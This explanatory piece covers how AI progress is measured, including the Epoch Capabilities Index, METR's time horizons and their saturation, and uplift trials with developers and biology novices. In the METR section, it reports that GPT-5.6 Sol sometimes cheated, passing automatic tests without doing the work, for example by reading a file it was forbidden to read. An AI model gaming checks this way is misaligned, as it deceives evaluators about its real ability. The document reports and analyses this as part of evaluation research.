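Suppose four AI models, W, X, Y and Z, have each taken an old test or a new one, and two have taken both. To keep the arithmetic easy, both tests have a slope of 1, and the old test has a difficulty of 0.

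| AI model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| X | 73% | 5% | 1 |
| Y | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Z | not taken | 50% | 4 |

The old test places W, X and Y at 0, 1 and 2. Y scores 12% on the new test. On the logistic curve, that score means the test's difficulty is two units above Y's capability, at 4. Z scores 50% on the new test, so its capability is also 4. This puts W and Z on the same scale even though they have never taken the same test.

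X is needed to determine the slope of the new test. With only Y in common, a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 3 would fit just as well, and Z would come out at 3. X should score 5% in the first case and 2% in the second. If the new test has 100 tasks, Z's lead over W therefore depends on whether X solved five of them or two. Overlap between tests matters so much for this reason, and an AI model that fails nearly everything on a new test makes a poor link.

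Ho and colleagues do the same with 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. They have 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and leave out AI models with three or fewer scores. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that make the curves best fit the scores. The predicted scores would stay the same if 10 were added to every capability and difficulty, or if all the capabilities and difficulties were doubled and the slopes halved. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande, a benchmark that tests common sense, to a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses different units, in which GPT-5's capability is 150 instead of 2.65. In September 2026 Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167.

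Statistical offices face a similar problem when they measure inflation. They can't follow the price of a video recorder from 1995 to today, because shops have stopped selling it. Instead they compare each period with the next, using goods on sale in both, and multiply the results. If prices rise by 10% in one year and 5% in the next, the chained index rises by 15.5%, even if few products stayed on sale throughout. In the ECI, the AI models that were run on both an old and a new test serve the same purpose as the goods on sale in both periods. In both kinds of index, an error in one link carries over into everything beyond it. But prices are already in money, so a rise of 5% means the same for bread as for televisions, whereas five points on one AI benchmark can't be converted into points on another without assuming a curve that relates scores to capability.

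Ho and colleagues' equation describes each AI model with a single number. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation in the results on average, and on those with more than 25 it accounts for 71%. Anthropic's AI models do better than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark that uses images, probably because the company concentrates on programming.

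The ECI also shows the rate of progress at the frontier nearly doubling in April 2024. Ho and colleagues tested how quickly the method detects such changes by running it on simulated data. It typically detected a doubling within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases with no change. If the prior probability of an acceleration were 10% and the method detected every real one, only about 23% of its detections would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to prompt further investigation.

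### Whether the units are equal

Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no existing scale of AI capability has equal units. On the Celsius scale, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. We need a capability scale with the same property to say that AI is speeding up, or that one release was a bigger advance than another. A test score can show who is better at mathematics, but someone who gets six answers right out of ten is not 50% better than someone who gets four.

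The size of GPT-6 Astra's advance over GPT-5.6 Sol depends on the scale. Astra's score was 8 times Sol's on the standard harness, but only 2.6 times when the AI models could keep their reasoning. On the logistic scale, the gap was smaller on the standard harness (3.0 units) than with the reasoning kept (7.4 units). The comparison with the reasoning kept mixes hidden and public games, since OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol's memory settings only on the public ones. The true size of the advance can't be determined from the scores alone.

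The ECI gets its units from the logistic curve, which Ho and colleagues chose partly because it is simple. They also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data about equally well. Lewis doesn't think this choice matters much on its own, because any reasonable curve gives the same broad picture. He objects mainly to the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in difficulty and slope. On some benchmarks the last few points may be far harder to gain than on others. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the AI models, not the distances between them.

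The tests also change along with the AI models. Builders design benchmarks to separate the models they expect to see soon, and since 2024 they have produced many tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which the models of that period became especially good at. Lewis finds that the average slope of benchmarks released since 2024 is about 1.5 times that of earlier ones, and he suspects that the acceleration of April 2024 comes partly from this change in what is tested. He calls his evidence far from conclusive, since the newer tests may simply be steeper, in which case the index has accounted for the difference correctly.

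Suppose true capability is a smooth function of the ECI, stretched in one place and squeezed in another. This distortion can't create a sudden doubling in the rate of progress, because it multiplies the rates just before and just after any given moment by the same factor. A false doubling could appear if the scale changed abruptly where the new tests take over from the old, which is roughly what Lewis proposes. It could also appear if progress sped up gradually, because the method fits two straight lines and might make a gradual change look sudden. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in time horizons, but Lewis thinks the same change in the tests could explain that as well.

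Lewis accepts that the order of AI models on the index is informative, and the order alone supports several useful conclusions. A model that does better across many benchmarks is probably more capable. The index can also predict a model's score on a benchmark it has not yet been tested on, and anyone can check the prediction against the result. Stretching the scale would not change the prediction, as long as the curves were redrawn to match.

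It is safer to state the gap between AI models in months than in ECI points. A model that is about as capable as the best one of eight months ago is eight months behind on any scale that puts the models in the same order. Stating the gap that Gringras and Salahshoor found in published studies in months therefore avoids the conversion from ECI points to doublings, which relies on equal units. However, a month is not a fixed amount of capability either, and eight months in 2026 may well cover more progress than eight months in 2022.

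## METR's time-horizon suite at the limit of its tasks

METR's chart of time horizons measures AI models in hours of skilled work, which are easier to understand than points on an index. Lee calls it the most famous chart in AI. Since May 2026 it has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because AI models can complete nearly all of METR's longest tasks.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

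*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each of them.

METR first times people on the tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new results, these people are contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI model and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in two hours and another in eight counts as four hours long.

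The AI model then attempts each task six times, in a harness that METR has chosen by trying the model on a small separate set of tasks. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, the same kind of curve that Ho and colleagues use for benchmarks:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H/t)))

Here t is the time the task takes people, H is the time horizon, and b is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. A computer looks for the values of H and b that best match the successes and failures.

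The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is usually far shorter. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These results give a b of about 0.4, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the model's odds of success by about a third.

In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, explains that a time horizon of five hours means an AI model can replace about five hours of a person's continuous work, with a 50% chance of success. People often misread it as the time a model can work alone, but the model usually finishes several times faster than the person would. The chance of success also varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which were close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on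 about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times are uncertain. METR thinks they are probably too long, because a contractor knows much less about the task than someone who does similar work every day. But leaving out failed attempts may make some too short, since the people who gave up might have needed the most time.

### Why the AI model has to fail

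Suppose a suite contains many one-hour tasks and ten eight-hour tasks. An older AI model solves 80% of the one-hour tasks and three of the ten eight-hour tasks. The logistic curve through those two results crosses 50% at 3.6 hours. A newer model solves 95% of the one-hour tasks and eight of the ten eight-hour tasks, and its curve crosses 50% at 51 hours. The table also gives the time horizon each model would have had with one more or one fewer success.

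| AI model | One-hour tasks solved | Eight-hour tasks solved | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 80% | 2 of 10 | 2.8 hours |
| Older | 80% | 3 of 10 | 3.6 hours |
| Older | 80% | 4 of 10 | 5.0 hours |
| Newer | 95% | 7 of 10 | 19 hours |
| Newer | 95% | 8 of 10 | 51 hours |
| Newer | 95% | 9 of 10 | 3,600 hours |

One lucky or unlucky task changes the older model's estimate by less than 40%, but one extra success raises the newer model's from 51 hours to nearly two years of full-time work. The lower end of the newer model's range is fairly secure because it solved most of the eight-hour tasks, while the upper end depends entirely on extending the curve beyond the longest task in the suite.

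Adding ten 64-hour tasks would largely solve the problem. If the newer model solved four of them, the curve through its results on the eight-hour and 64-hour tasks would cross 50% at 40 hours. Solving five would raise the estimate only to 64 hours, and solving three would lower it only to 29 hours.

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly fitting the curve to random resamples of the results. When an AI model fails only a few of the long tasks, some resamples contain hardly any failures, and the upper end of the interval rises sharply.

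### From one hour to "at least 16 hours"

At first, AI models failed many of the tasks in METR's suite. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary published with the paper, the models of that time almost always succeeded on tasks that take people under four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that take people more than about four hours. The best model had a time horizon of about an hour.

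By December 2025 the suite was running short of hard tasks. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was over 20 hours, more than four times the estimate, which METR attributed to noise from limited data. Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), released in January, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The intervals for recent AI models became much narrower.

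The new suite also changed old results. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks to 3 hours 34 minutes on the new ones, although the model was the same. If the time horizon doubles every four months, this revision equals more than two and a half months of progress. METR attributes such changes mostly to the different tasks and random noise, and slightly to new testing software.

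On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when data are scarce. Too strong a penalty makes the curve too flat, and for an AI model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to a 50% success rate at a longer task length. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about six weeks of progress.

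Noise was a much bigger problem. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice that for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, but the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up. David Rein, a co-author of the original paper, warned on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Although the interval includes GPT-5.2's estimate of about six hours, Opus 4.6 is very probably the better model, because both attempted the same tasks and an unusually easy task would have helped both.

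METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated, about a month after the release of Time Horizon 1.1. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with the warning about 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the result as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. The interval is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but it covers only chance variation in which tasks and runs METR used. It leaves out the risk that the curve has a different shape beyond the longest tasks, and the upper end depends on that shape.

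In mid-August, Mythos Preview was still the latest entry on METR's time-horizon chart, and METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the AI models without a time horizon. METR posts results only for public models and warns against treating the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

METR tested one later AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release and published a summary on 26 June. Sol's estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated, meaning that it passed the automatic test without doing the job, for instance by finding the answer in a file it was not supposed to read. The estimate was 11 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a difference equal to a year and a half of progress at one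 doubling every four months. METR did not consider the figures robust.

METR uses AI models and keyword searches to flag runs that may involve cheating, and several people then review them. These reviews matter more on a saturated suite, because the few long tasks have so much influence on the result. In the example above, reclassifying a single success as cheating reduced the time horizon from 3,600 hours to 51 hours.

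### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's doubling times depend heavily on the years included.

| Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, from 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, from 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The three figures for Time Horizon 1.1 date from January 2026, before the March correction. The correction lowered the estimated time horizons of recent AI models most, so the corrected doubling times should be somewhat longer.

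These fits give very different dates for when AI models will reach a time horizon of one working month, about 167 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, models would take 11 months at the fastest rate and two years at the slowest. The recent data are more relevant if the pace has changed, but they include fewer AI models, and those models have the widest intervals. An essay on LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, estimates growth of about ten times a year, compared with three times before 2024, and notes that earlier evidence of a speed-up rested on six data points. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with a checkable result) takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets.

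*How to game the METR plot* makes the more fundamental criticism that the logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost by itself, since any new AI model that solves one more task will continue the trend. METR also tends to add only models that it expects to advance the frontier, and developers are trying to get better at this kind of task.

The criticism is partly right. With a logistic curve on a logarithmic scale of task length, a steady improvement in the odds of success becomes a steady multiplication of the time horizon. But METR fits the curve for each AI model without using release dates. If models had taken twice as long to improve, the doubling time would have been twice as long, and if they had stopped improving, the chart would have gone flat. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola to the time horizons in the original paper, and an exponential fitted them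 much better. The rate of growth is therefore a real finding, though a smooth trend is weaker evidence of a law of progress than it appears.

### Why longer tasks come slowly

For the ten 64-hour tasks in the example, three people per task would work a total of 1,920 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that costs $192,000, compared with $3,000 for ten one-hour tasks. The actual cost would be higher because METR can use only successful attempts but must also pay an expert who gives up after a week. Fox also notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that tasks become more expensive to build and check as they get longer.

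Timing people on long tasks is probably limited more by the availability of skilled programmers than by money. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, for all of its work. But each attempt at a 64-hour task takes a week and a half of full-time work, and few skilled programmers have that much free time. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

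METR can't make a long task by joining short ones. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. A long task has to be one connected job, such as debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new fault. An outsider must also be able to start it without weeks of briefing, and a program must be able to score the result. Few month-long projects meet all these conditions.

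If time horizons double every four months, they would quadruple during eight months of building and timing new tasks, so making the tasks four times as long would only keep pace. Testing a new AI model adds at least one or two weeks. The runs should take about a day, but the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to review suspicious runs.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member wrote that her January 2026 forecast looked too low within weeks. She no longer thought it plausible that AI models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and she doubted that her colleagues could create similar software tasks long enough to measure the true time horizon by then. She pointed to AI models that had written a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the measured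 time horizons suggested. However, these jobs were very precisely specified, and developers choose such projects to show off partly because they expect them to work.

### Longer tasks, judgment and money

On 20 November 2026 METR published results from a new suite, TH2, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, by METR's estimate, and that others are more open-ended.

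The reported doubling time is 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. If that is right, the slowdown predicted in the LessWrong essay had not begun by late 2026. But the exact figure depends on the estimated lengths of the longest tasks. After a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives a time horizon only 26% longer than a doubling time of four months does. If the estimates for the newest and longest tasks were 26% too high, and those for the older tasks were correct, a true doubling time of four months would appear to be 3.6. An expert estimating the length of a month-long task could easily be wrong by that much.

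TH2 also includes tasks that require judgment and matter for automating AI research. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

On the first task, Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These reports are hard to reconcile, but could both be true if the bar is lower than actual usefulness, for example if a design can be competent without being worth running. On either account, the models had improved but people were still better at this work. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

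These tasks bring back a problem the original method avoided, because different people have to score the answers and their standards may drift as they get used to better AI models. A verdict such as "borderline above the bar" also can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

In July METR had proposed a different measure, the "expenditure horizon", for how well an AI agent optimises something. METR illustrates it with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in as little time as possible. The contest has no answer key that an AI model could exhaust, since an entrant can always try for a faster time. METR can also compare agents with past human entries instead of paying experts for weeks of work on an invented task.

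AXRP's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) discusses whether AI models are improving partly because developers spend more on running them. METR limits the text and time that a model may use in each run, but a single time horizon doesn't show how much a success cost. Comparing AI agents with human teams at equal budgets would take spending into account. For example, an agent might improve a program more than a human team does when each has $1,000 to spend, but less when each has $100,000. A company could use that comparison directly, but it would apply only to problems with a number to optimise, which excludes designing a good evaluation.

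### Are the tasks and the people realistic?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Many of his objections come from METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task, so the tasks leave little room for judgment. None involves working or competing with others, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake. He also objects that METR timed an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of people much like its own staff.

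METR concedes much of the first point. In its follow-up work, AI models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program ran tests. An informal METR research note from March 2026 found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Kwa also agrees that many people overstate the precision of the time horizons and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't support, though he stands by the core results.

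How much these faults matter depends on whether the reader cares about the level or the trend. If METR's contractors took twice as long as ordinary professionals on every task, every time horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would still be right. The trend is wrong only if the error changes with the length of the task. For instance, if the contractors were about as fast as other people on ten-minute tasks but took four times as long on ten-hour ones, the chart would show faster progress than really occurred. Witkin's objection to the small sample is therefore most serious for the long tasks, for which METR has the fewest measured times.

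METR has also estimated time horizons for other kinds of work and found similar exponential growth but very different levels. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The similar growth supports using the chart to judge the pace of progress, but the differences in level are a good reason not to use it to predict which jobs AI can do.

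### Half the time, or four times in five

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, objects to the 50% bar. A worker who failed at half of all jobs would not be very useful, unless someone could easily tell the failures from the successes.

METR replies that measuring a time horizon at a 99% success rate would require many more tasks, and very short ones. The curve fitted for Opus 4.5 gives a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, and would give about seven seconds at 99%. At that level, a few faulty tasks would affect the result more than the AI model's ability would. The 50% time horizon usually needs the least data to estimate. METR also reports that the 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels.

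The 50% success threshold is defensible for measuring the trend, but the 80% threshold is more useful to an employer who needs reliable work. Opus 4.5's time horizon at 80% was less than a tenth of its horizon at 50%.

### Minutes at work, hours on the suite

Naam argues that even the 80% time horizons are far too high for real work. He estimates 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, compared with about nine and six hours when he extends METR's chart using the ECI. The extrapolated values are 33 and 41 times as long as his estimates, but METR did not measure them. The highest measured 80% time horizon on the chart he uses is four hours, for Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times his estimate for OpenAI, though newer AI models would presumably have scored above four hours if METR had been able to test them.

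Part of the gap comes from using an 80% success rate. The November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of OpenAI's research tasks that AI agents complete by themselves, grouped by how long OpenAI estimates the tasks would take a person. Fitting a logistic curve through the two published percentages for each month, placed at the geometric midpoints of the two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour ranges, gives rough time horizons for OpenAI's work.

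| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% time horizon, calculated | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% time horizon, calculated | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At a 50% success rate, the October time horizon is over two hours. It had grown by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, a doubling time of five months, which is close to METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, it grew by only about 30%, a doubling time of more than a year and a half. The same data can therefore suggest rapid progress or near-stagnation, depending on the success rate chosen. The 80% values are much less certain, because they lie far below the two-hour tasks from which the curve starts. The October 80% value of 16 minutes matches Naam's estimate partly by coincidence, since he used more detailed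 data and adjusted the result upwards.

In METR's data the two time horizons grew together, but at OpenAI they apparently did not. One likely reason is that some real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as an ambiguous instruction from a researcher or a broken tool. If 15% of tasks fail this way, an AI model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% do, no AI model can reach 80%, however short the tasks are. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, but its size is uncertain.

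Success also varied by kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished AI models for users. Combining such different tasks flattens the curve of success rate against task length, which puts the 80% point further below the 50% point.

Naam's figures and METR's measure different quantities. METR's times come mostly from outsiders who start without background, while OpenAI's are estimates of how long its own research tasks would take. METR's tasks are complete and clearly specified, and a program checks whether the model has succeeded. An agent at OpenAI has to work out what a colleague wants and produce something the colleague can use, working in a large body of existing code. If maintainers reject half of the code that passes its tests, as METR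 found, a model that passed every test would succeed only half the time by the maintainers' standard, so it would have no 80% time horizon.

The difference in human times alone could account for much of the gap. At the upper end of the range Naam accepts, specialists are ten times as fast as METR's contractors, so a task that takes a contractor nine hours takes a specialist less than one. Naam's factor of 33 for OpenAI would then fall to 3.3, about seven months of progress at one doubling every four months. If the difference in speed is smaller, more of the gap would be due to the messiness of real work. Naam's data are good evidence against reading METR's hours as the length of assignment an AI company can hand to an AI model, a reading METR also rejects. They are weaker evidence that progress has slowed, given the five-month doubling time at 50%.

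OpenAI could find out how much each difference contributes. It could pay outside contractors to do a sample of its internal tasks, time the contractors as METR does, and have both a program and the researchers who requested the work judge the AI model's results.

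## Trials with people that ended after the AI had changed

A time horizon describes what an AI model can do by itself. Uplift studies are experiments that measure how much AI helps people by comparing people working with it to people working without it. METR's two trials with software developers were uplift studies, and the second had problems because many developers would no longer work without AI.

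### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial, which recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the programmer could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

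The programmers had to describe each job before the coin flip. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or finished changes. Those counts can go up with AI even if nobody gets more done, because AI may write longer code or people may split the same work into smaller pieces.

The programmers finished 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without. The jobs with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, but by chance they were also slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own predictions. After adjusting for this, Becker and colleagues found the 19% slowdown. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% cut, and those in machine learning a 38% cut.

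Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and the projects were large, with over a million lines of code on average. The AI was also unreliable. Programmers accepted less than 44% of what it wrote and spent 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its work. A better AI model could fix the unreliability within months, but a programmer with five years' experience on a project will still know it well.

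Becker and colleagues warn that later AI models might speed up the same people on the same projects. They already had preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a fix, though it tended to leave out tests and documentation.

### The 19% in circulation

METR published the result in July 2025, so the measurement lag was short at first, but it grew as people kept citing the figure. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025), written that same month, said that AI coding tools have important limitations "for now, at least". IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, which is about a later study, repeats that some developers took 19% longer with "AI coding tools" but doesn't give the year or name the AI models.

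METR posted an update in February 2026, which spread much less widely than the original result. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) describes the original result as having been "all over the place", but its writer found the update only months later. Other readers overstated the update, and *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects posts that presented it as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

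Many uses of the original figure are also broader than what it measures. Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that it covers only time savings, which are one aspect of productivity.

### When the comparison group leaves

The second trial began in August 2025 and had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR again chose at random which tasks they could do with AI.

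| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later estimates are consistent with AI having had no effect. The evidence that the effect changed after the first trial is stronger. If the early estimate and the later one for returning developers were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in 40. However, six of the original 16 developers did not return, and they may have differed from those who did.

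METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the table suggests. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, in case they were randomly assigned to work without AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

A trial can greatly understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI saves nothing on five of them, one hour on each of three, and three hours on each of two. All ten tasks would take 40 hours without AI and 31 with it, a saving of 22.5%. If the developer withholds the two tasks on which AI saves three hours, the other eight take 32 hours without AI and 29 with it, and the trial measures a saving of about 9%.

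Suppose four such developers take part in the trial, and a fifth with the same workload, who would save 60% on everything, refuses. The true saving for all five is 30%, but the trial still measures 9%.

Repeating the trial with better AI could even show a smaller saving when the true saving has grown. Suppose the next AI model saves three hours on each task where the old one saved one. The true saving for the first developer rises to 37.5%. But that developer now withholds five tasks, and the measured saving falls from 9% to zero because AI saves nothing on the five that remain.

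All this assumes that developers know which tasks AI will speed up, and in the first trial they were wrong about its average effect. They may still be able to tell the better tasks from the worse ones. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent reanalysis, estimates a speed-up of 12% on tasks where developers predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. That gap could be partly noise, but it is in the direction METR's argument needs. The reanalysis also adjusts for missing tasks and developers, using assumptions chosen to lean towards a large effect, and gets a speed-up of about 20% instead of 6%. So selection could plausibly have hidden most of the effect, but probably not an enormous one. (Staff at Anthropic claimed in October 2026 to work up to 12 times faster with a much newer AI model, but METR considers those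 polls very weak evidence, Infobae reports.)

Some developers also left tasks unfinished if they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task ambiguous. If a developer spends an hour supervising three agents, and they finish three tasks that would each have taken an hour without AI, the measured time saving is zero if each task is counted as an hour and two thirds if each is counted as 20 minutes. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent AI models do speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial is "now unreliable".

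### What METR could run instead

METR's update lists six alternatives. The simplest is to run short, intensive experiments that pay developers more and take less of their time. At the second trial's rate of $50 an hour, a developer who spends 20 hours on a task without AI, instead of two hours with it, earns an extra $900 for the additional 18 hours. The first trial's rate of $150 would raise that to $2,700, which would probably bring back some of the missing tasks.

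METR could also choose the tasks itself, so that nobody could withhold any. But then the developers would be working on unfamiliar problems, and familiarity was one of the main reasons AI slowed them down in the first trial, so the two trials would measure different things.

Another option is to assign each developer to work either always with AI or never with it. This stops people from choosing tasks based on the random assignment, but METR expects it to make recruitment harder, since some people would have to give up AI completely. The design also needs more participants, because differences between developers no longer cancel out. If those differences accounted for a fifth of the variation in task times, 800 tasks from 57 developers would carry about as much information as 220 independently assigned tasks.

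The remaining options are questionnaires, tests of AI agents working alone, and records of ordinary work. Questionnaires can mislead, since people in the first trial thought they had sped up when they had slowed down. Tests of agents are quick to repeat but leave out the person. Records of ordinary work can cover far more people than an experiment, and nobody has to give up AI. IT Brew reports that researchers from MIT and the Wharton School studied over 100,000 developers and found that AI agents that edit code alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, proposed changes by 65% and software releases by only 20%. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on which output one counts. Without random assignment, it is also hard to rule out that the people who adopted AI differed from the rest in other ways.

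### Novices in a laboratory

It is easier to keep a comparison group when the participants don't already depend on AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that modelled steps in producing a virus. They all received four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the web, and the other 76 to use the web alone. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions.

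Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the trial mainly by how many people completed three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

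After the main analysis, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is 85.5%. This analysis is more informative than the main result, but it deserves less confidence than a planned one because they chose the method after seeing that few people had finished.

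The AI group also made more partial progress. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues recorded, more people got through with AI than without it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the same few people may account for several of the 21. Still, counting steps keeps information that would be lost by recording only who passed. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a similar study, had argued that such experiments should examine how AI changes what people do, not only whether it helps.

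The web-only group may have had some help from AI too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants can use chatbots after hours. If a quarter of a comparison group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the AI group does, a true difference of 20 percentage points will be measured as 15. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the trial's computers and network, and only four of the 76 people without access reported using AI occasionally. Leaving those four out did not change the conclusions. Keeping AI away from comparison groups will get harder as it spreads through ordinary websites.

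We can learn fairly little about later AI models from the trial. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to novices with brief training who used the AI models of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. They switched off the companies' safety filters, which should have made the AI more helpful than the public versions, but many participants didn't make full use of it. For example, 40% of those with access never showed the AI a picture of their work.

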